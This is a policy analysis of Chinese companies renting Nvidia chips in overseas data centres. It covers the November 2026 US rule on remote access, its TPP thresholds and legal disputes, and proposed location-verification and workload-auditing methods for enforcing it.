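No public count covers all the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The largest well-described plan is from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to deploy about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Aolani was buying the servers from Aivres, which had also supplied Indosat. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion.

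The table converts the reported deals into H100 equivalents, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.3 H100s. The Apex figure assumes that each of the 1,055 systems was a 72-chip rack like Indosat's. The prices support this, since Apex's systems cost $3.45 million each and Indosat paid about $3.1 million a rack.

| Arrangement | Blackwell chips | H100 equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,304 | 5,300 | Installed in October 2025 |
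| ByteDance in Malaysia | 36,000 | 83,000 | Planned in March 2026 |
| Apex and Megaspeed | Up to 76,000 | Up to 175,000 | In contracts from 2024 and 2025, deliveries unknown |
| Moonshot in Europe | 8,000 or more | 18,000 or more | Under discussion, no known deal |

The first three arrangements add up to about 260,000 H100 equivalents, or less than 2% of the world's AI computing power in January 2026. The true total could be higher because other deals have probably gone unreported. It could be lower if Megaspeed never received some of the systems or if one of its contract amendments replaced the other. As a rough check, $4.8 billion, the value of Megaspeed's purchases, would buy about 110,000 chips at the price Indosat paid per chip.

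A small share of the world's chips can still train a very large model. If ByteDance's 36,000 chips worked as a single cluster at 40% utilisation, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks and match Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute in six months. If the plan went ahead, renting abroad has therefore given at least one Chinese company a realistic way to carry out a frontier-scale training run.

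Smuggled chips should be counted separately from rented ones because they leave their lawful owners' control. In one American case, a network smuggled at least $160 million of H100s, H200s and related items. It used front buyers and relabelled the chips with an invented brand, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations involving allegedly smuggled semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Experts consulted by the New York Times thought smugglers might have brought hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China. If so, smuggling could have supplied at least as much computing as the rentals in the table. If investigators prove that Megaspeed diverted chips, some of its purchases should be counted as smuggled instead.

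### Should Chinese companies be allowed to rent?

Supporters of rental, such as Egan and Heim, argue that the chips stay outside China and the provider can cut off access. The events of November 2026 partly support this argument, since Asian data centres lost Chinese customers soon after the United States changed its rules. The United States could not have cut off access to smuggled chips in the same way.

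Rental also brings money to American suppliers. Nvidia says the United States cannot win the AI race if the world's infrastructure depends on foreign chips. A second Tom's Hardware article notes that strict controls encourage Chinese companies to develop their own chips and use the grey market. Allowing China to import more American chips would not necessarily end demand for rental. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Washington has permitted some H200 sales, but Beijing has blocked the chips at the border to protect its own chip industry.

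Opponents reply that the customer can train the same model in Malaysia as in China. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips overseas, and accused the Commerce Department of helping to give away America's lead. Cutting off access after training ends is too late to keep the model from the customer, who may already have copied its weights. Even for a model as large as Trinity Large, the weights would fit on a portable drive.

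The power to cut off access is more useful when the customer is running a model. A laboratory that serves millions of users from rented chips needs those chips every day, and would have to move or reduce its service if the provider closed its account. Serving users was reportedly Moonshot's main purpose in Europe. A rule could in principle allow rental for serving models and forbid it for training, but bare-metal providers would have trouble enforcing it.

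A provider may also be reluctant to act. If Megaspeed had turned Apex away, it might have had to return a deposit of more than $2 billion, and Apex could have claimed the equipment pledged to it. The United States had no direct power to order a foreign provider to close an account, though it could threaten to withhold future chips. Nvidia has reportedly asked cloud providers to make at least 51% of their sales to non-Chinese customers. That limits each provider's dependence on China, but a company with 100,000 chips could still rent nearly half of them to Chinese laboratories.

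Much of the disagreement depends on what Chinese companies would do without these rentals. If they could easily switch to Chinese chips, a ban would mainly deprive American suppliers of revenue. But neoclouds proposed to charge Moonshot a premium, which suggests they did not expect it to find a substitute easily. A ban would therefore probably slow some Chinese developers for a time and give Chinese chipmakers more customers and more money to improve their products.

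## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers of AI chips have needed a US licence to ship to a data centre abroad if they know it rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced this requirement in an interim final rule. The rule is in effect, but BIS is collecting comments and may revise it. Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies on this scale need a licence to continue, even if their chips arrived years ago. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to its export rules.

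### Earlier attempts to control rental

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology. In earlier guidance that WilmerHale describes as widely cited, BIS reasoned that a cloud provider sends none of these to a customer who only uses its machines.

In October 2023, BIS issued a rule that, from 17 November, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered in one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rental. As US controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips.

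In its last days, the Biden administration published a much broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country, and controlled the weights of some of the most advanced closed models. Each customer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

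Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce it. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS also told suppliers to treat a cloud provider training models for Chinese companies as a red flag, which is a warning sign that an exporter has to resolve before shipping. BIS was concerned about models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so most rental could continue.

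A January 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register allowed some chip sales to China, on condition that the buyers screened their own remote users. The same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give BIS explicit authority over cloud access to chips, and BIS had lobbied for it. The bill had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

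BIS issued the rule, but other parts of the government wrote it. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Two days before the announcement, the Treasury secretary publicly complained about Commerce's delay in blacklisting Megaspeed.

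### What needs a licence

The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. It requires a licence when all three of these conditions are met:

- Someone exports advanced AI chips, sends them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. Servers containing the chips also count, as do related software and technology.
- The chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to covered companies.
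- The supplier knows this, or knows that it is highly likely.

A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore covered. BIS decides licence applications case by case.

Export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. That exemption does not apply under this rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier cannot avoid the rule by building a controlled American chip into a foreign-made server.

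The rule also covers chips that stay where they are. Suppose a Malaysian data centre operator installs 2,000 H100s for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, so the operator needs a licence before the new rental starts. It needs one even if another company imported the chips. According to WilmerHale, American companies get no exemption for their foreign data centres, so Amazon would need a licence for the same rental.

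### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

BIS does not say how many chips make up 12 million TPP. National Law Review works it out for common types.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2.6 million | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3.9 million | 4 |

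Running 758 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation gives:

758 chips × 8,760 hours × 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP an hour ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes a model carries systemic risk. The same chips could match Trinity Large's training compute in about 50 days, but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The limit therefore rules out unlicensed frontier-scale training at a single data centre, but still allows a Chinese company to train a fairly large model.

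Renting 758 H100s for a year would cost about $15.6 million at the March 2026 contract price. Their servers would draw just under one megawatt, not counting cooling. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but a much smaller one can now need a licence. A one-megawatt load is too small for an outsider to identify from electricity use, so enforcement will depend mostly on companies' records.

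Some of the clusters already described would exceed the limit if a covered company rented them abroad:

| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect's 512 H200s | 8.1 million | Two-thirds |
| Moonshot's 32 B300 servers, at eight chips each | 13.8 million | Just above |
| INF Tech's 32 racks in Indonesia | 83 million | 7 times |
| Arcee's 2,048 B300s | 111 million | 9 times |
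| ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwell chips | 1.3 billion | 108 times |

INF Tech could keep only four of its 32 racks without exceeding the limit. The location of Moonshot's servers is not public, so it is unclear whether the rule applies to them.

TPP measures the chips' maximum speed, so the limit is easier to apply than a FLOP threshold. The operator only has to count the chips it makes available, without estimating their utilisation or finding out whether the customer is training a model. But the limit doesn't account for how long a customer uses the chips, so a customer that kept its cluster just below 12 million TPP could pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year.

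Clusters with the same total TPP can also train models at different speeds. The B300's rating is 50% higher than the B200's mainly because Nvidia sped up its 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use more for running models than for training them. A covered company could therefore train faster on 333 B200s than on 222 B300s, although both clusters are just under the limit.

### Adding up sites and customers

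The rule counts chips in "linked data centres" together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing them among connected buildings. Linked data centres share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be digital, without a dedicated cable. For example, if an operator's software manages 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia as one pool, the rule counts 12.7 million TPP for a covered company with access to all of them.

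Many cloud companies run their sites as one pool, so this could affect a lot of them. Morrison Foerster suggests they consider separating covered customers' computing from the rest. It is less clear how the definition would apply to decentralised training. Sites that train copies of one model share a workload over the internet, but they may have different owners who know little about one another.

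The law firms also differ on whether the limit applies to each customer or to all covered customers together. WilmerHale counts the access that covered companies receive, which suggests a combined total. Katten describes the limit as computing provided to "a" company from a restricted country, which suggests a limit for each customer. The opening of the rule itself, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does not settle the question because it refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another.

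Suppose a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Each customer has 6.3 million TPP, about half the limit, but together they have 12.7 million. The data centre needs a licence only if BIS adds the two totals. A cautious operator would assume that BIS does so until it says otherwise, and Morrison Foerster recommends that companies raise the question in their comments.

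Under either reading, BIS does not add up what one company rents from unconnected operators. A covered company could therefore rent more than 12 million TPP in total without any of its suppliers needing a licence under section 744.24. The suppliers might not know about each other, which was also a weakness of the 2024 customer-identification proposal.

### Knowing the customer's customers

Each chip supplier has to find out whom a foreign data centre serves. Suppose a server maker sells to a data centre in Germany, which rents some of its machines to a British AI company. The checks would work like this:

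1. The server maker asks the data centre for the results of its customer checks and keeps them in case BIS wants to see them.
2. The data centre finds out whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the British company.
3. It also finds out whether the British company is renting the computing on to a covered company, or using it to train or supply models for one.
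4. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use. The server maker has to resolve the doubt or get a licence before it ships.
5. If the server maker ships without a licence, it has to warn the data centre that renting more than 12 million TPP to covered companies later would require one.

The rule gives data centres a commercial reason to identify their customers, because those that don't may be unable to buy more chips. Because it works through hardware suppliers, BIS does not need to inspect every data centre, and the rule affects foreign operators that the 2024 proposal would not have covered.

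Long rental chains will make the checks difficult. A European neocloud that rents an entire cluster to a hyperscaler would have to ask who uses the machines, and the hyperscaler may not want to share its customer list with a competitor. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to this information.

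Ownership is another source of uncertainty. The licence requirement depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, but the customer checks also cover who owns or controls the company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says BIS seems to be treating control as part of the test for an ultimate parent. Jones Day goes further and describes companies controlled by Chinese owners as covered.

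The ownership checks matter for companies like Megaspeed, where it is unclear who ultimately has control. According to National Law Review, BIS added the checks to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. But a supplier that finds a Chinese investor with a 30% stake still has to decide whether that stake amounts to control.

The rule does not require data centres to send BIS a regular list of their customers, so the information mostly stays with the companies. Officials will still know more than before about who rents the chips, mainly from licence applications or by asking for records.

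### The 90-day deadline

Data centres that were already renting more than the limit to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Operators starting new rentals of this kind must obtain a licence first. Suppliers with chips in transit on 19 November had 30 days to complete delivery under the old rules.

Operators must obtain a licence by the deadline, not just apply for one, so they also depend on how quickly BIS decides. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. For example, an operator might have signed a five-year contract but installed only half the chips by November.

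If BIS refuses a licence, the operator may have to end a rental it was counting on to repay its loans. Neoclouds in Europe reportedly wanted Moonshot to pay more in advance because of this risk.

### The exception for recommender systems

A data centre needs no licence under section 744.24 for computing that covered companies use only for "commercial recommender systems". These systems rank or suggest products, services or content, as an online shop or social media feed does. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that create new content do not qualify, and Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) says the exception also excludes recommender systems with generative models built in.

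ByteDance could benefit most from this exception, because TikTok depends on recommendations. If ByteDance used all 36,000 of its planned chips in Malaysia to recommend videos, the data centre would not need a licence for the rental, even though the cluster would be more than 100 times the limit. If ByteDance also used the cluster to train a chatbot, the exception would no longer apply.

The exception for recommender systems depends on knowing what the chips are doing, while the rest of the rule mostly depends on counting chips and identifying customers. BIS says recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But a customer can switch the same chips between recommender systems and other AI work by changing the software, and a data centre that rents out bare metal has little way of telling whether this has happened. BIS will therefore rely heavily on what customers tell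 their suppliers.

### Five countries and the UAE

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion. The requirement applies to any number of chips and to customers of any nationality. A Malaysian neocloud that wants 64 H100s for a local university therefore needs a licence, unless another exception applies. When deciding whether to grant a licence, BIS considers national security, the strength of the destination country's export controls and how well that country cooperates with US enforcement.

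Recipients with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States are exempt, provided the supplier reports each month's shipments to BIS by the first business day of the next month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the report must contain:

- the parties to the sale and their ultimate parents
- the chips' destination and any additional end users
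- the product, its export classification and its TPP
- the quantity and date

These reports will give BIS a much better record of how many chips American companies have in the five countries. But the reports need not list everyone who later rents the chips, so they will be more useful for tracing hardware than for identifying cloud customers.

The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Amazon can expand in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. If licences are slow or hard to get, more of the region's rental capacity may end up with the hyperscalers and large American neoclouds. American companies still need a licence under section 744.24 if they rent too much computing to covered companies.

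The United Arab Emirates is not one of the five countries, but the rule seems to cover it on different terms. BIS does not mention the UAE in the rule's summary, but Holland & Knight reports that the rule contains a separate licence requirement for it, with an exemption for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. According to Mondaq, US law already required licences for most of the Middle East before the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* lists an easing of controls for the UAE in July 2026. The worldwide limit on renting to covered companies also applies there.

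BIS wants other governments to help enforce the rule. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. It could also blacklist the companies involved. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting other senior officials.

### What the rule leaves out

The new rule does not cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review explains that section 744.24 applies to exports and transfers within foreign countries, not to chips that stay in the United States. A Chinese company could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the new licence requirement, but the same rental in Malaysia would need a licence. Other controls, such as those on military uses, may still apply.

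US authorities can inspect a data centre in Texas more easily than one in Malaysia, and they can order the Texas centre's owner to cut off a customer. But they first have to know about the customer, and American providers still have no general duty to identify who rents their chips. The 2024 proposal would have addressed this gap, and the Remote Access Security Act might too, depending on how BIS used its new powers.

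Section 744.24 lets companies from countries not on the restricted list rent as many chips as they like, provided they are not acting for a covered company. An Indian or French start-up could rent enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run, and the rule would not require anyone to report it. The rule is meant to limit what Chinese and other covered companies can do, so it does little to help a government find large training runs in general.

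BIS also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. According to Jones Day, the new rule covers chips used to train or supply models for covered companies. But once a company has trained a model within the limit, it can use the weights for years, and section 744.24 does not restrict what it does with them on its own machines.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The rule's legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS already required a licence for chips going to Chinese companies, and under section 744.24, whether a shipment needs a licence depends partly on who the data centre's customers are.

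WilmerHale doubts that the law allows everything in the rule. It argues that BIS seems to be regulating a service provided by foreign companies, which BIS's own guidance had put outside the export rules. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. Congress described the bill as expanding BIS's authority, which would have been unnecessary if the 2018 Act already gave BIS that power.

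BIS's case is strongest for new shipments, because a supplier is sending physical chips and BIS is only asking how the recipient will use them. The case is weaker when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has, because BIS has to call that change a "transfer" even though the chips' owner and location stay the same.

The 90-day requirement is the hardest part of the rule to justify. An operator that continues an existing rental has not shipped anything or changed how it uses the chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the operator would break by continuing without a licence. BIS states only that such an operator may "face future export restrictions".

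That threat could work even if a court later rejected part of the rule. Most data centres need to replace their chips every few years, and BIS can make it hard for them to buy new ones. A neocloud that depends on Nvidia may prefer to give up one customer rather than risk its future supply.

### Was some rental already illegal?

BIS also claims that some rentals have needed a licence since 2023. It says in the introduction to the new rule that chips can be "for an entity" in China even if that entity never owns them. Under this reading, the 2023 requirement applied if a covered company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's computing power.

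This test and the new limit can give different results.

| Example | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50% of the data centre? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 of 10,000 H100s | Yes | No |
| A Chinese company rents 300 of 400 H100s | No | Yes |
| INF Tech rents all 2,304 Blackwell chips in a data centre | Yes | Yes |

In the second example, the rental is well below the new limit, but the chips' supplier may still have needed a licence under the 2023 rule. If INF Tech was the only user of the chips in Jakarta, as the third example assumes, their supplier would also have needed a licence under BIS's reading, although lawyers had described the deal as legal.

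If a company broke the 2023 requirement, BIS advises it to report itself, which can reduce the penalty. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along without anyone noticing.

The wording of the 2023 rule gives BIS some support, since "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity". A data centre that buys chips solely to fill a Chinese company's order could reasonably be said to have bought them for that company. But BIS's actions at the time suggest a narrower meaning. When BIS introduced the requirement in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it discussed Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres as a problem it still had to address, and it left its guidance on cloud computing in place.

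Companies were uncertain about even the simpler parts of the 2023 requirement. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the requirement still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). A supplier therefore had good reasons to believe rental was allowed, though that belief might not protect it from an investigation.

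### Nvidia's limit and the first effects

A cloud provider could meet Nvidia's reported condition, that at least 51% of sales go to non-Chinese customers, without complying with the new rule. Meeting it at each data centre would usually keep Chinese companies below BIS's 50% test, but the provider could still exceed the new limit of 12 million TPP. A data centre that rented 49% of its capacity to Chinese companies would pass that limit once it had about 1,550 H100s. Nvidia's condition allows larger data centres to serve more Chinese customers, but BIS's limit does not rise with the size of the data centre.

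Within two weeks, the new rule led Asian data centres to look for American tenants to replace Chinese ones. Some operators apparently either decided not to wait for a licence or did not expect to get one.

These data centres may not be able to rely on American tenants for long. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that President Trump has commented on possible restrictions on American companies' data centres abroad, although it is unclear what he intends. BIS is accepting comments on its own rule until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before existing services need licences.

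## Checking where a chip is and what it is running

The November rule depends mostly on what data centres tell their suppliers about their customers. Technical checks could test some of those statements against evidence from the chips and the buildings that house them. They can look at where a chip is, what kind of job it is running, or how many chips a site has. None of these facts identifies the customer renting the chip.

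### Timing a chip's reply

A location check has to work indoors, and against an owner who may want to mislead it. GPS signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre and are cheap to fake, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The report recommends timing the chip's replies to a message instead:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message that nobody could have predicted.
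2. The chip signs the message with a secret key that its maker stored inside it, and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip.
3. The landmark measures the time for the round trip.
4. The landmark converts this time into the greatest possible distance to the chip.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second, so the last step is a short calculation:

greatest distance = 300,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

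A round trip of 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 km. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. Even Hainan, an island province south of the mainland, is almost 2,000 km away, and a round trip from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. But the 750 km circle also includes Kuala Lumpur, so this result would not show whether the chip had moved from Singapore to Malaysia.

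A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. IAPS illustrates this with measured times between cities. A message from Tokyo takes an average of 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km a second, so the sender must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. A message from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which allows for any distance up to 4,848 km. Officials who received that result would have to investigate whether the chip was in China or in Japan with a poor connection.

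Internet routes can be very indirect. IAPS reports that a signal's round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. Landmarks therefore need to be close to the chips, especially near China. Some links, such as lasers between satellites, are faster than fibre, so a cautious official would use the speed of light in a vacuum to calculate the maximum distance. The Tokyo chip could then be up to 1,400 km from Osaka, just far enough to be in Shanghai, but a landmark in Tokyo would rule that out.

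Combining results from several landmarks makes it possible to estimate a chip's position. An unsigned document with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites experiments in Europe (with 80 landmarks) and the United States (with 450) that achieved an accuracy of about 100 km. To reduce the effect of network congestion, the document suggests that the landmark take about 20 measurements in a row and keep the shortest. It also recommends repeating the test over hours or days before accusing an owner of moving a chip.

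### How the test can fail

A chip that is switched off, disconnected or still in its box can't reply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the test reveals little during shipping and storage, when smugglers often divert chips. The US official who found unopened boxes at Megaspeed could not have used it to learn where they went next. But if a registry showed where each chip should be, officials could at least notice when a chip had never replied.

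Delaying a chip's replies only makes it look further away, so its owner can't use delays to fake proof that it is near a landmark. Tampering with the landmarks is a bigger risk. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key, which would undermine the test. They propose identifying each chip by features of its hardware instead. Their method correctly recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

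In Avellar and Grunewald's own judgement, the timing test is still highly effective compared with the other checks they consider, because evading it takes effort and risks detection. The test has had little practical use so far, although developers have tried a basic version on H100s.

The test also doesn't show who is using the chip. The unsigned document leaves out cases in which an adversary rents chips in a permitted country. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta could have passed every location test.

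### The Chip Security Act

Members of both US parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of checking the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times article *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in mid-November that the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

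On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that this made passage much more likely, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The act was still not law, and Congress had not published the final text. According to Eastland, the act would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

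The final defence bill was also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions against Chinese companies remotely using chips in foreign data centres. Those provisions cover rental directly, while the Chip Security Act mainly covers smuggling.

Cost is a weak objection to location checks. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a simple system with a few dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is higher, at up to $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The yearly figure matches the 100 to 500 servers, at about $25,000 each, that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes. The top of that range is about the price of four racks like those Indosat bought.

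The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objects that the required technology is "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman, repeats this warning and compares the bill with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded to that law by building satellites without American parts, and the columnist fears that chip buyers will likewise turn to Chinese suppliers.

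Foreign customers may also distrust a chip that reports to an American company. Transformer reports that Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, after the bill's introduction. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches" for turning them off remotely. The timing test doesn't need a kill switch, and it doesn't read the customer's data. But the unsigned document suggests that chips could eventually slow down or stop after failing a location check, which would give customers a better reason to worry.

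The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, answers fears of government surveillance by pointing out that companies would receive the location reports and tell the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects customers' privacy better than a constant feed to the government, but officials would again depend on Nvidia to notice a problem.

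### Nvidia's own location software

By December 2026 Nvidia was already requiring some customers to use a tool of this kind. It had announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring the condition of its chips. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026. A small program on each server collects data on the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

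In early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol in the service to become official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to chips. The service was still voluntary for everyone else, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that customers could then prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audited them.

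Nvidia's decision weakens the industry's claim that location checks may be infeasible. But Nvidia set no deadline and did not explain exactly how an audit would confirm a location, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes. Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

The Fleet Intelligence program runs on the server's operating system, which the customer controls in a bare-metal rental. A neocloud might therefore need its customer's help to keep the program running, and would have to require that help in the rental contract.

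Nvidia supports the software on the H100's generation of chips and on two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but only the newer two can use the service to prove that they are genuine and that nobody has altered their built-in software. For an H100, an official would have less assurance that the reports came from the right chip.

### What a provider can see without reading the data

Workload classification is the attempt to infer what kind of job a customer is running from signals the provider can see from outside, such as number of chips, hours of use, power draw and network traffic. It matters because the FLOP thresholds in Europe, California and New York apply to training. A government that wanted to let Chinese companies rent chips only for running finished models would also need to distinguish that use from training.

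The table shows the patterns that an observer would usually expect. A customer's software can change any of them.

| Signal | Pretraining | Running a model for users | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How chips work together | Thousands on one job | Small groups, each with its own copy of the model | Some groups generate answers while others update the model |
| Traffic inside the cluster | Regular bursts at every step | Mostly within each group | New parameters after each update |
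| Traffic to and from outside | Little after the training text arrives | Many requests, varying with the time of day | Usually little |
| Power use | High and steady for weeks | Rises and falls with demand | High, but less regular |

Trinity Large shows how distinctive pretraining traffic can be. The model has 400 billion parameters, so at two bytes each, the corrections for one training step come to 800 gigabytes, and the cluster completed a step about every 20 seconds. All 17 trillion tokens of training text, at roughly four bytes each, would come to less than 70 terabytes, which is less than the corrections from 100 of the run's 139,000 steps. An observer would therefore expect heavy, regular traffic between the chips and very little from outside.

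Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise as training. During the last stage of INTELLECT-3, 44 of the 60 working servers were generating answers, which is the same kind of computing as running a finished model. A provider that owned only those 44 servers could reasonably conclude that its customer was not training anything. Training across several owners' sites is also hard to spot, because methods such as DiLoCo exchange data far less often than ordinary training does.

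The accuracy of such guesses on rented clusters is uncertain. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying computing use without protected hardware as an unsolved problem. A classifier that worked on one provider's machines might fail on another's, where the chips, network and software differ. Tests on cooperative customers would be weak evidence about a customer who wanted to disguise a job, for example by adding useless work to even out its power use.

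For now, a classifier's result is more useful for choosing which customers to question than for proving that one of them broke a rule. For example, a provider might ask for an explanation if a customer said it was running a chatbot but its 2,000 chips drew steady power day and night and exchanged data in regular bursts.

### Auditing each customer's computing

Measuring how much computing a customer used is easier than identifying the job it ran. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which cloud providers would report each large customer's total computing use to BIS or an approved auditor twice a year. Providers would calculate the total from the chips' peak speed, utilisation and time in use, then check it against the chip-hours billed. Providers that could not measure utilisation would estimate it from power use or assume a standard value. Assuming a standard value can cause a large error,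 as it would have for Trinity Large.

This kind of audit would reveal more about the user than a location test, because each total belongs to a named account. Officials would benefit most if they could combine reports from different providers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share information, as American banks do to detect fraud. But they rate these audits as less effective than the timing test and relatively invasive. An account name may also belong to a reseller or shell company, so officials would still need the customer checks that BIS requires of suppliers.

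Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects some of the data that such an audit could use, including power use and chip utilisation. Officials could compare this data with the provider's own records. Nvidia presents the measurements as a way to find faults and idle chips, and customers might object if it passed them to a government for another purpose.

### Proving a fact about a job without revealing it

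Some chips can encrypt the data they are working on, so that even the server's owner can't read it. This is called confidential computing, and it happens in a protected part of the hardware called a trusted execution environment. It appeals to customers who don't want a cloud provider to see their code or model weights. The provider can still count the chips and measure their power use and traffic, but it can't check the job by looking at the code or data. Bare-metal rental limits the provider in much the same way.

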